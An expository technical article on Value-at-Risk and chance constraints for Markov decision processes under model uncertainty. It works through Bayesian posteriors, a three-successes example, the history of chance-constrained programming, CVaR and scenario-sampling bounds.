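# Value-at-Risk and chance constraints for sequential decisions when the model is uncertain

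## Acting when the model itself is uncertain

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a quantile, the largest value that an uncertain quantity reaches with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Banks use VaR mainly to measure trading losses, and operations researchers use chance constraints for plans that have to work in most circumstances. Both tools also serve a decision maker who must act repeatedly in a system known only through limited data. Many models may then fit the data tolerably well, and the decision maker can look for a way of acting that does well under most of them, with "most" fixed in advance as a number.

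The usual alternative is to estimate the system's parameters and plan as if the estimates were true. Delage and Mannor (2010) note that strategies planned this way often perform quite differently from what their designers expected, because estimates from data always leave some ambiguity about the model. More data would help, but collecting it can be unacceptable. For example, *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) uses a model of sepsis treatment in intensive care, where collecting more data could mean trying an unfamiliar treatment on a patient just to learn what it does.

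### Models, policies and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of repeated choice. At each step the system is in some state and the decision maker picks an action. The decision maker then receives a reward, and the system moves at random to its next state, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. The state describes the customer and the contents of the cart, the action is the product the shop suggests next, the transition probabilities describe how customers respond, and the reward is the profit at check-out.

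A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind looks only at the current state and gives either one action or a probability for each; more elaborate policies may look at the whole history. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward at step t count γ^t times its face value. The return of a policy is the expected total discounted reward under one fixed model. "Expected" matters here. The return has already averaged over all the ways in which customers might happen to behave, so for a given policy and a given model it is a single number. For a finite MDP and a policy that looks only at the current state, that number comes from a system of linear equations:

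v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r

Here T is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the policy, r is the vector of expected rewards, and v lists the return from each starting state. v is linear in r but depends on T through a matrix inverse, so a small change in one transition probability affects every later step.

The return can also be written in a second form, which later optimisation methods rely on. A policy's occupancy measure d(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which it takes action a in state s, calculated by summing γ^t times the probability of that state-action pair at step t over all steps. The return is then the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs. If the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, each policy has one occupancy measure, so its return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards with fixed weights. When the transitions are unknown, the occupancy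 measure, and therefore the weights, can change from one candidate model to the next.

### A probability distribution over models

To weight the candidate models, the decision maker starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses beliefs before any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule into a posterior. The Dirichlet distribution is a convenient prior for transition probabilities because updating it only requires counting. It has one positive parameter per possible next state, and each observed transition adds 1 to the matching parameter. Suppose the shop has shown one product ten times to customers in the same state, and six bought it, three kept browsing and one left. A uniform prior with parameters (1, 1, 1) then becomes a posterior with parameters (7, 4, 2), whose mean gives a purchase probability of 7/13. When there are only two possible next states, the Dirichlet distribution is called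 a Beta distribution.

Valdettaro and Faisal warn that when there are many possible next states, the counting rule with a generic prior can put far too much probability on outcomes that nobody has seen. With 1,000 possible next states, a prior parameter of 1 for each, and 20 observations that all led to the same state, the posterior mean still gives the other 999 states a combined probability of 999/1,020, or about 98%. One remedy is to shrink the prior parameter in proportion to the number of outcomes. Another is to use a model that expects most transitions to be impossible. Any guarantee computed from the posterior depends on this choice of prior.

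Unknown rewards work the same way. If the prior on a mean reward is normal and the measurement noise is normal with known variance, the posterior is also normal. Much of the literature takes the rewards as given and studies unknown transitions, which *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) describes as the hardest case.

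### Two kinds of uncertainty

Given a posterior over models, a policy's total reward varies for two reasons, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues separate with two thought experiments. In the first, an experimenter runs a policy many times on a single MDP. The total reward differs between runs because transitions and rewards are random. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty, and it would remain even if the experimenter knew the model perfectly. In the second, the experimenter draws many MDPs from the posterior, runs the policy many times on each, and records only the average total reward for each MDP. These averages differ because the models differ. This variation is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more data.

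The law of total variance, which Valdettaro and Faisal apply to MDPs, splits the variance of the reward total G exactly along this line. With M for the unknown model,

Var(G) = Var over M of E[G | M] + average over M of Var(G | M)

The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. With unlimited data the first tends to zero, while the second need not.

This criterion averages the reward within each model, then takes a quantile of those averages across models. Benyamine and colleagues write the general objective as ρ(E[total discounted reward | M]), where the expectation is over trajectories within one model M and ρ is a risk measure, such as VaR, applied across models. A policy scores badly if its average performance is poor in too many plausible models, but not because of unlucky trajectories in a model where it performs well on average.

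The modeller must still choose whether a single unknown model holds throughout (a static model) or a new one is drawn at every step (a resampled model). In a small example from Benyamine and colleagues, the two differ even in their mean returns. A process gives a reward of 1 at each step until it ends, the discount factor γ is 1/2, and after each step the process continues with probability X, where X is uniform between 0 and 1. If X is static, the expected return given X is 1/(1 − X/2), and its mean over X is 2 ln 2, about 1.386. If X is resampled at each step, the mean return is 4/3. The static mean is higher because a high X helps at every step, and these gains compound. The static version is the right one when the uncertainty comes from limited data about one real system. In this example, the 5% quantile of its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.025), about 1.026.

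An older line of work takes quantiles of the random total reward in an MDP whose model the decision maker knows. In *Percentile Objective Criteria in Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*, Filar, Krass and Ross (1989; developed further in a 1995 paper) asked whether some policy can bring the long-run average reward up to a target with a given probability. If every state can be reached from every other, the best achievable probability is 1 for targets up to the optimal average and 0 for anything higher, because chance averages out over an infinite run. Over a finite horizon it does not average out. In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) explain that dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP step by step using the values of its states, then fails in its usual form because quantiles do not add up across steps as expectations do. They instead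 fix a target, minimise the probability of ending at or below it, and raise the target for as long as that probability stays under the permitted level. To make this minimisation solvable, they include in the state the reward still needed to reach the target. In *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let the transitions be unknown and learn them over many episodes, but their quantile is still of the total reward within an episode. All these quantiles measure aleatoric risk, so "VaR" in a paper's title does not show whether the quantile covers random outcomes or uncertainty about the model.

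### Value-at-Risk and the chance constraint are one problem

Fix a policy π and write R(π, M) for its return under model M. With M drawn from the posterior, R(π, M) is a random quantity. Let δ be the risk level, the posterior probability of falling short that the decision maker accepts. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the definition

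VaR_δ(R) = the largest t such that P(R ≥ t) ≥ 1 − δ

although they write α for δ. Conventions vary a good deal. Benyamine and colleagues label the same quantity by α = 1 − δ, and writers on finance usually measure losses, so that their VaR sits in the upper tail. Xia and Pan use the smallest λ with P(R ≤ λ) ≥ δ, which agrees with the definition above except where the distribution function is flat at height exactly δ. Such flat stretches do occur with a finite list of models. If 20 equally likely models give returns of 1, 2, and so on up to 20, then at δ = 0.05 the definition above gives 2, because 19 of the 20 models reach it, while Xia and Pan's gives 1.

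The chance-constrained version of the problem introduces a promised level y as an extra variable:

maximise y over π and y, subject to P(R(π, M) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

This problem is equivalent to maximising VaR. For a fixed policy π, P(R ≥ y) cannot increase as y rises, so if one value of y satisfies the constraint, every smaller value does too. The upper end of this feasible range is also feasible, because if R reaches every level below y, it also reaches y, which makes P(R ≥ y) continuous from the left. This largest feasible value is VaR_δ(R(π, M)) by definition, so maximising over both y and π gives the policy with the highest VaR.

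The equivalence also holds for a target b set in advance. The requirement P(R ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ holds exactly when VaR_δ(R) ≥ b. A regulator who demands a minimum return with 95% posterior probability is therefore constraining the same 5% quantile that a planner might maximise. Maximising this quantile is known in the MDP literature as the percentile criterion and is NP-hard in general.

### Three successes out of three

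A minimal example has one state and two actions. The old action succeeds with known probability 0.60. The new action has succeeded in all three of its trials, but its true success rate p is unknown. Each success gives a reward of 1. If the decision maker commits permanently to one action, that action's expected return is its success rate divided by 1 − γ, so it is enough to compare success rates.

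A uniform prior on p is Beta(1, 1). After three successes and no failures, the posterior is Beta(4, 1), with density 4x³ and distribution function x⁴. The posterior mean is 4/5. The δ-quantile solves x⁴ = δ, so it is the fourth root of δ, which is 0.473 for δ = 0.05 and 0.669 for δ = 0.20. The worst case is 0, since the posterior density is positive arbitrarily close to 0.

| Criterion | New action | Old action | Choice |
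|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.800 | 0.600 | New |
| 20% quantile | 0.669 | 0.600 | New |
| 5% quantile | 0.473 | 0.600 | Old |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.600 | Old |

Applying the chance constraint leads to the same decisions. The posterior probability that the new action is at least as good as the old one is 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.870, so the new action is acceptable at a required probability of 80% but not at 95%. The decision changes at δ = 0.1296.

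After n successes in n trials, the distribution function of the success rate is x^(n+1), so the 5% quantile rises with each success. A fourth success raises it to 0.549 and a fifth to 0.607, at which point even the cautious decision maker switches. The worst case over all conceivable rates, however, is still 0 after a thousand successes. A worst-case method can therefore learn from data only if it excludes some models, and its quality depends in large part on which ones it excludes.

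Spreading risk across actions can also improve a quantile, though it never improves the mean. Suppose two new actions have each succeeded three times out of three, and their posteriors are independent. A policy that chooses between them by a fair coin toss at every step has a success rate equal to the average of the two unknown rates. Its posterior mean is still 0.80, but its 5% quantile is about 0.585, against 0.473 for either action alone, because the two rates are unlikely to both be very low. The best policy under a quantile may therefore be randomised, and the decision maker cannot find it by scoring each action separately.

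The example also assumes that the decision maker commits in advance. A policy that tries the new action and switches back after a few failures could improve on both rows of choices. Benyamine and colleagues allow such history-dependent policies in their general formulation, whereas Valdettaro and Faisal consider only policies that depend on the current state alone.

### What the guarantee promises

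At δ = 0.20, the guarantee for the new action is that its true success rate has an 80% posterior probability of being at least 0.669, given the prior and the three trials. Lobo and colleagues explain VaR at δ = 0.05 similarly, as a level that the true return reaches in 95% of the transition models. Both probabilities describe uncertainty about which model is true.

Neither describes what will happen on the next attempt. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), for instance, uses δ to bound the probability that the policy fails to achieve a return of at least y "when deployed", which is easy to misread as a claim about a single run. Under the definition of return used here, the deployed policy achieves that return if its expected total is at least y, even if a particular run returns less. In the example, the next attempt with the new action fails with probability 0.20 on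 average over the posterior. If the true rate were exactly 0.669, the new action would fail about one time in three, and the guarantee would still have held.

A quantile over models addresses only the epistemic part of the variance, so its guarantee leaves out the aleatoric part. The variance formula splits the total variance of a single attempt, 0.16, into 0.027 epistemic and 0.133 aleatoric. After 80 successes in 100 trials, the epistemic part would fall to about 0.0016, while the aleatoric part would be 0.162. A quantile over single attempts would be useless for this choice, because actions with success rates of 0.60 and 0.80 both fail more than 5% of the time, so the 5% quantile of one attempt's reward is 0 for each.

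VaR also does not limit how bad the worst 5% of models are. The 5% quantile of the success rates is 0.473, and it would still be 0.473 if all the rates below it were zero. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst 5% of rates, which here is 0.378.

The prior matters most when data are this scarce. A sceptic who starts from Beta(1, 2), which adds one imaginary failure to the uniform prior, has a Beta(4, 2) posterior after the same three successes. The posterior probability that the new action reaches 0.60 drops from 0.870 to 0.663, and the 20% quantile from 0.669 to about 0.510. A decision maker who would have switched at that risk level under the uniform prior now keeps the old action.

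## Chance constraints and quantile objectives, 1959–2000

Chance constraints came out of a problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey in the 1950s. The company had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) addressed this problem in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. According to Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, the team at first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game and planned for the opponent's most damaging move. This model fit poorly because the weather does not respond to the company's plans. The company's policy was also to supply all demand, but some cold weather created more demand than it could meet, and it had already fallen short several times. No plan could satisfy a rule that had to hold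 in every case, so the team looked for one that held in almost all cases.

Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented the general method. With x for the decision and ξ for the random quantities, a chance constraint reads

P(g(x, ξ) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Charnes and Cooper were concerned with planning over time, using decision rules that respond to new information. The theory is simplest for single-stage problems, in which the planner chooses x once, before learning ξ. The mathematics is the same whether ξ represents next winter's weather or an unknown model drawn from a posterior.

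In the easiest cases, the chance constraint becomes an ordinary constraint with no random elements. Suppose demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the company wants its stock to cover demand with probability 95%. The stock must then be at least the 95% quantile of demand, which is 100 + 1.645 × 20, or about 132.9. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, studied when more general problems have such an equivalent. They considered three kinds of objective, which are to optimise an expected value (the E-model), minimise a variance (the V-model), or maximise the probability of reaching a fixed target (the P-model). A quantile objective reverses the P-model by fixing the probability and maximising the target.

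### Separate and joint constraints

Most plans have to meet several conditions, and the planner must decide whether each one separately, or all of them together, should hold with probability 1 − δ. *Sequential Convex Approximations to Joint Chance Constrained Programs*, by Hong, Yang and Zhang, illustrates the difference with a number x that should be as small as possible but at least as large as each of m independent standard normal variables. Replacing the variables by their means gives x = 0, which satisfies all the conditions with probability 0.5^m, or less than 0.001 for m = 10. Ten separate 95% constraints raise x to 1.645, but the ten conditions then hold together with probability 0.95^10, about 60%. A joint 95% constraint requires x ≈ 2.568.

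As a shortcut, the planner can divide δ among the conditions, because by Boole's inequality the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Allotting 0.005 to each of the ten gives x = 2.576, hardly more than necessary. But if the ten variables always took the same value, x = 1.645 would be enough, and the shortcut would still give 2.576 because it ignores dependence.

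*Summary of András Prékopa's Scientific Results*, an admiring account from RUTCOR, Prékopa's own research centre at Rutgers University, also criticises Charnes and Cooper mainly for ignoring dependence. It faults them for constraining each condition individually and credits Prékopa with the general joint version. The summary also describes a five-year plan for Hungary's electricity sector, on which Prékopa worked with Deák, Ganczer and Patyi. A plan based on expected values had a joint reliability of only 10%. A plan with 95% reliability was quite different but did not cost significantly more.

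### The Gaussian linear case

When the coefficients of a linear condition are random, the decision multiplies the random quantities, and the margin of safety depends on the decision itself. Consider the constraint

P(aᵀx ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ

where b is fixed and the coefficient vector a is normal with mean ā and covariance matrix Σ. The lecture notes *Chance constrained optimization* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009) give the standard solution. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself normal, so aᵀx has mean āᵀx and variance xᵀΣx. Its standard deviation is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)x, or ‖Σ^(1/2)x‖ in symbols. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

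P(aᵀx ≤ b) = Φ((b − āᵀx) / ‖Σ^(1/2)x‖)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Because Φ is strictly increasing, this probability is at least 1 − δ exactly when the fraction inside is at least Φ⁻¹(1 − δ). Multiplying by the standard deviation and rearranging leads to

āᵀx + Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) ‖Σ^(1/2)x‖ ≤ b

If the standard deviation is zero, both the original constraint and this one reduce to āᵀx ≤ b.

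The left side is a mean plus a safety margin, which is 1.645 standard deviations for δ = 0.05. When δ ≤ 1/2, the multiplier Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is zero or positive. The length of a vector is a convex function by the triangle inequality, so the left side is convex in x and the set of feasible decisions is convex. This is a second-order cone constraint, meaning that a linear function bounds a length, and standard solvers handle large problems with many such constraints. When δ > 1/2, the multiplier is negative and the argument fails. The same formula appears in MDPs with normally distributed rewards, with the occupancy measure in place of x.

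The notes apply it to a portfolio of ten assets with a limit of 5% on the probability of a loss. Under this limit, the best portfolio has an expected return of 7.51%. Without it, the best expected return is 10.66%, but the probability of a loss is 20.3%. These figures imply that the limit cuts the standard deviation from about 12.8 to 4.6 percentage points. An equal split across the ten assets has a lower standard deviation, about 3.9, but its expected return is only 3.41%, so it loses money with probability 18.9%. These results depend on the normal distribution being accurate in the tail, and the notes call a confidence level of 0.999 meaningless unless the modeller is sure about the tails.

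### When the feasible set is convex

If the feasible set and the cost are both convex, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. Without convexity, a planner may have to search the whole set.

Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, found that with random thresholds the joint probability is often not a concave function, but its logarithm is for an important class of problems. The constraint can be rewritten in logarithms without changing which plans satisfy it. For example, if x₁ must reach ξ₁ and x₂ must reach ξ₂, and the two thresholds are independent, the joint probability is F₁(x₁) · F₂(x₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the thresholds' distribution functions. Its logarithm is log F₁(x₁) + log F₂(x₂), and each term is concave for the normal distribution and many others. Miller and Wagner also showed that a joint constraint with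 normally distributed coefficients is not concave.

In 1971 Prékopa, in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming*, proved a general theorem that also covers dependent variables. A function f is log-concave if f(λu + (1−λ)v) ≥ f(u)^λ · f(v)^(1−λ) for all points u and v and every λ between 0 and 1. The theorem carries this property over from densities to probabilities, and its simplest statement is in a sequel, Prékopa's *On logarithmic concave measures and functions*. If ξ has a log-concave density, then all convex sets A and B satisfy

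P(λA + (1−λ)B) ≥ P(A)^λ · P(B)^(1−λ)

where λA + (1−λ)B contains every point λu + (1−λ)v with u in A and v in B.

Suppose that the pairs (x, ξ) for which the plan works form a convex set. Let A be the set of ξ for which plan x works, and B the set for which plan y works. By convexity, the mixed plan λx + (1−λ)y works for every ξ in λA + (1−λ)B, so by the theorem it works with probability at least P(A)^λ · P(B)^(1−λ). If P(A) and P(B) are both at least 1 − δ, so is this product, and the mixed plan is also feasible. This holds for both single and joint constraints, at any risk level.

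The normal distribution has a log-concave density. Prékopa showed that the Dirichlet distribution does too if all its parameters are at least 1, so the online shop's posterior, with parameters (7, 4, 2), has a log-concave density. If a modeller sets the prior parameters below 1 because there are many possible next states, the posterior loses this property whenever unseen outcomes keep their parameters below 1.

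A log-concave posterior is not sufficient, because the pairs (x, ξ) that satisfy the condition must also form a convex set. They do when a linear condition has random thresholds, but not when its coefficients are random. Even with a single variable, ax ≤ 1 holds at a = 4, x = 1/4 and at a = 1/4, x = 4, but fails at their midpoint, a = x = 2.125, where the product is about 4.5.

In *Probabilistically constrained linear programs and risk-adjusted controller design*, Lagoa, Li and Sznaier (2005) proved that the linear constraint P(aᵀx ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ has a convex feasible set if the random coefficients a have a symmetric log-concave density. Symmetry means that equal deviations in opposite directions are equally likely. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, state the result with the condition δ < 1/2. An earlier paper, *On the convexity of probabilistically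 constrained linear programs*, had covered uniform distributions on symmetric convex sets, such as a box centred on the origin. A normal posterior is symmetric, but the Beta(4, 1) posterior after three successes in three trials is not.

With a finite list of models there is no density, and convexity can easily fail. Suppose there are 25 equally likely models, a risk level of 0.05 and a required return of 0.9. Action A returns 0 in model 1 and 1 in all the others, while action B returns 0 in model 2 and 1 in all the others. Each action meets the requirement with probability 0.96, so each is feasible. A policy that divides its time evenly between them returns 0.5 in models 1 and 2, so it meets the requirement with probability 0.92 and is infeasible, even though it is the midpoint of two feasible policies. The 5% quantile also falls, from 1 for either action alone to 0.5 for the even mixture.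 Mixing the two new actions with three successes each raised the quantile, so a mixture can move it in either direction, and a method that improves a policy in small steps may get stuck at a poor one.

### A convex set that is hard to check

Convexity is of limited use if a planner cannot tell whether a plan is feasible. Nemirovski and Shapiro note that when the coefficients a are uniform on the unit box and b is fixed, the feasible set is convex for δ < 1/2, but the probability P(aᵀx ≤ b) is hard to compute. This probability is the volume of the part of the box on one side of a hyperplane.

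Lovász and Simonovits (1993) credit Dyer and Frieze, and also Khachiyan, with the proof that computing the volume of a polytope exactly is #P-hard. The problem is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to verify, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time. Khachiyan's proof appeared in *The problem of calculating the volume of a polyhedron is enumerably hard* (1989). Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, credits Dyer and Frieze in 1988 with the case of a box with a single linear cut. Citing Khachiyan, Nemirovski and Shapiro report that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the probability even to within an error ε in time polynomial in the dimension and ln(1/ε).

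Rough estimates are much easier. With 10,000 random draws of a, a planner can estimate a 5% failure probability with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, whatever the dimension. Gunluk gives a deterministic polynomial-time estimation method for a box cut by one linear constraint with nonnegative coefficients. The hardness result therefore matters most when δ is tiny or the optimiser needs very precise values. At δ = 10⁻⁶, 10,000 draws would usually contain no failures.

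Nemirovski and Shapiro call a chance constraint with both a convex feasible set and an efficiently computable probability a "rare commodity". For a linear constraint with random coefficients, the only examples they knew were distributions obtained from a rotationally symmetric one by a linear change of variables and a shift. The normal distribution is the simplest of these.

### What Value-at-Risk leaves out

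A planner who can compute a quantile may still doubt that it is the right thing to optimise. Suppose a position loses nothing with probability 96% and loses L with probability 4%. The 5% quantile of the outcome is 0 whether L is 1 or 1,000.

Operations researchers had a related dispute about chance constraints. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) compares them with recourse models, in which the planner can correct a shortfall afterwards at a cost. It concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The heating-oil problem gives this view some support. When the company could not meet demand, the crisis required extraordinary measures from outside. A chance constraint limits how often such shortfalls happen but does not account for their cost.

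In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed a set of axioms for risk measures and called a measure that satisfies them coherent. For a score ρ of uncertain returns, where higher is better, the axioms are:

- **Monotonicity:** if R₁ ≥ R₂ in every model, then ρ(R₁) ≥ ρ(R₂).
- **Translation:** adding a certain amount c to the return adds c to the score.
- **Homogeneity:** multiplying the return by k ≥ 0 multiplies the score by k.
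- **Diversification:** ρ(R₁ + R₂) ≥ ρ(R₁) + ρ(R₂).

The diversification inequality is the only one of these axioms that VaR can violate. Writers who measure losses reverse it and call it subadditivity. In the 25-model example, actions A and B each have a VaR of 1. The sum of their returns is 1 in models 1 and 2, and 2 in every other model, so its VaR is 1, less than the 2 obtained by adding their separate VaRs. VaR satisfies the inequality when returns are jointly normal and δ ≤ 1/2, because it is then the mean minus a nonnegative multiple of the standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations.

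Incoherence and non-convexity are closely connected. Homogeneity and diversification together imply that a mixture scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parts. If the return is also linear in the decision, the decisions that reach a given score form a convex set. VaR lacks this property in general, so a mixture of two actions can fail a requirement that both actions meet.

### Conditional Value-at-Risk

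CVaR, the average over the worst δ share of outcomes, satisfies all of these axioms. It also depends on the size of the loss. For the position that loses L with probability 4%, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of 4% with the loss and 1% without, so CVaR is −0.8L.

Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that makes CVaR convenient to optimise. For returns it reads

CVaR_δ(R) = max over t of { t − E[(t − R)₊] / δ }

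where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a continuous distribution, the slope of the expression in braces is 1 − P(R < t)/δ. The expression therefore rises until t reaches the δ-quantile and falls after that, so the best t is the VaR itself. The planner does not need to know it in advance and can maximise over t and the decision x together. If the return is concave in x, the expression is concave in t and x jointly, because t − R is then convex and taking the positive part preserves convexity. With a finite list of models and linear returns and constraints, the problem becomes a linear program.

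A CVaR constraint also implies the corresponding chance constraint. Suppose CVaR_δ(R) ≥ b, and let t be a value that attains the maximum. Then t − E[(t − R)₊]/δ ≥ b, or

E[(t − R)₊] ≤ δ(t − b)

The left side cannot be negative, so t ≥ b. If t = b, the expected shortfall below b is zero, and R ≥ b with probability 1. If t > b, every model with R < b has a shortfall t − R greater than t − b, so these models contribute at least (t − b) · P(R < b) to the left side. Hence (t − b) · P(R < b) ≤ δ(t − b), and dividing by t − b gives the chance constraint P(R < b) ≤ δ.

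Satisfying a chance constraint does not guarantee satisfying the corresponding CVaR constraint. A position with a 4% chance of losing 1,000 and no other losses meets the requirement to lose nothing with probability at least 95%, yet its CVaR is −800. Replacing a chance constraint with a CVaR constraint therefore gives a conservative approximation, an easier problem whose feasible solutions all satisfy the original constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that this approximation is the tightest in a family of convex approximations that they build from generating functions. However, the expectation in the CVaR constraint can be hard to compute, even for a linear condition with independent random variables.

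The CVaR approximation can be stricter than the planner intended. An example in the MIT notes maximises revenue over five variables subject to ten random linear constraints, which must hold jointly with probability 90%. In new samples, the CVaR solution satisfies them about 96% of the time, with a revenue of 3.60. A plan based on expected values has a revenue of 7.98 but satisfies the constraints only 3% of the time.

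For the new action with three successes in three trials, the formula gives CVaR exactly. The distribution function of its success rate p is x⁴, so E[(t − p)₊] = t⁵/5, and the expression to maximise is t − t⁵/(5δ). The maximum occurs at t = δ^(1/4), which is the VaR, and equals four fifths of the VaR. At δ = 0.05, the CVaR is 0.378, as given earlier, and the VaR is 0.473. At δ = 0.20, the two criteria lead to different decisions because the new action has the higher VaR but its CVaR is 0.535, below the old action's 0.60. A decision maker who uses CVaR switches to the new action only if δ exceeds about 0.316, compared with 0.130 for VaR.

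VaR is still useful because it gives the level a plan will reach with 95% probability, which is something people want to know. Where a fixed minimum separates success from failure, as with a regulator's requirement, the probability of missing that minimum may matter more than the average size of the miss.

VaR also exists for every distribution, whereas CVaR requires a finite mean. In a discounted MDP with bounded rewards the mean always exists, but CVaR is still hard to estimate because it depends on the models about which the data usually reveal least. If a modeller moves 1% of the posterior weight to a return of −1,000 when all other returns are close to 1, the 5% CVaR falls by about 200, while the 5% VaR moves only to what was roughly the 4% quantile. CVaR's sensitivity is useful if the −1,000 is a real possibility, but a nuisance if it comes from a careless prior.

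## Replacing a chance constraint with sampled scenarios, from 2004

A planner can often draw samples from a distribution without being able to compute probabilities under it. With a Dirichlet posterior over transition probabilities, for instance, a computer can draw thousands of models in seconds, but no simple formula gives the probability that a policy's return reaches a required level. The scenario approach needs only the draws. Engineers had long used it as a rule of thumb when Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, which appeared online in 2004, gave an explicit bound on how often its solutions fail. The method has three steps:

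1. Draw N scenarios ξ₁, …, ξ_N independently from the distribution.
2. Replace the chance constraint P(g(x, ξ) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ with the N ordinary constraints g(x, ξᵢ) ≥ 0.
3. Solve the resulting problem for x.

The new problem contains no probabilities. If each scenario allows a convex set of decisions, the set of decisions allowed by every scenario is also convex, because an intersection of convex sets is convex. The trouble with mixing actions A and B in the 25-model example cannot arise here, because a decision must succeed in every sampled scenario.

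### Two probabilities and 90 models

The solution depends on the draw, so the guarantee involves two probabilities. Let V(x) be the violation probability of a decision x, meaning the probability that a new scenario breaks the constraint. The planner wants V(x) ≤ δ, but an unlucky draw may contain only favourable scenarios and lead to a decision that fails more often. With x_N for the solution from N scenarios and P_N for probability over the whole draw, the guarantee reads

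P_N(V(x_N) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − β

When the scenarios are drawn from a posterior over models, δ concerns uncertainty about which model is true, while β concerns only the randomness of the computer's draw. The sampling confidence is 1 − β.

In the simplest case, the policy π is fixed and the planner chooses only the promised level y. The scenario problem maximises y subject to R(π, Mᵢ) ≥ y for every sampled model Mᵢ, so its solution is the lowest sampled return. That return exceeds the true VaR only if all N sampled returns do. Each exceeds it with probability at most 1 − δ, so for independently drawn models the probability that all do is at most (1 − δ)^N. With δ = 0.05 and N = 90, this is 0.95^90, or about 0.0099. The lowest of the 90 returns is therefore a lower bound on the 5% quantile with 99% sampling confidence, regardless of the number of states, the number of uncertain parameters or the shape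 of the posterior.

Increasing the sampling confidence requires relatively few additional models. Lowering β from 0.01 to one in a million raises the requirement from 90 models to 270. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001, with β still at 0.01, raises it to 4,603.

The resulting bound is cautious. For the new action with three successes in three trials, the true 5% quantile of the success rate is 0.473, but the lowest of 90 draws has a median of 0.296. A 91st draw would fall below the other 90 with probability 1/91, so on average the bound is near the 1.1% quantile. Drawing more models while keeping the lowest return makes the bound more cautious, because the lowest return moves towards the worst case.

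### From one variable to many

An optimiser with many variables to adjust can fit its decision closely to the sampled scenarios and do badly on others, so it needs a larger sample. Nemirovski and Shapiro credit the early answers to Calafiore and Campi and to de Farias and Van Roy. They quote the bound of Calafiore and Campi, which for a convex problem with d variables is

N ≥ (2d/δ) ln(12/δ) + (2/δ) ln(2/β) + 2d

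With 200 variables and δ = β = 0.01, the scenario approach requires 285,063 scenarios. Nemirovski and Shapiro conclude that it is hard to apply even to medium-sized problems.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a much sharper result. If the scenario problem is convex and has a solution, then

P_N(V(x_N) > δ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) δ^i (1 − δ)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

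where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The right side is the probability that N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability δ give fewer than d heads. For d = 1 it reduces to (1 − δ)^N, the formula behind the 90 models. Chernoff's inequality for binomial tails shows that the sum is at most β whenever

N ≥ (2/δ)(ln(1/β) + d)

For the 200-variable problem, this gives about 40,900 scenarios, one seventh of the earlier figure. Solving the binomial formula numerically lowers the requirement to about 23,400.

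No general bound in terms of N, d and δ can improve on the binomial formula, because the formula holds with equality for a class of problems. One of them is to find the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. The problem has three variables, which are the strip's slope, height and width. The formula gives a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵ that the strip contains at least 99% of the underlying distribution. An intermediate bound from 2006 gives a "confidence" of −47.4, so it provides no guarantee.

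### Why the number of variables matters

A support constraint is a constraint whose removal changes the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them, however many scenarios the planner draws. In a linear program with two variables, for example, the optimum typically lies at a corner where two constraints meet, and removing any other constraint leaves it in place. In the fixed-policy problem, the solution depends only on the model with the lowest return. Because a solution depends on at most d scenarios, its success on the other N − d is evidence that it will also succeed on new ones. Later work calls the number of scenarios that determine a solution its complexity, and *Scen-Opt* (2026), which presents a software toolbox for convex problems, uses this term to describe scenario theory.

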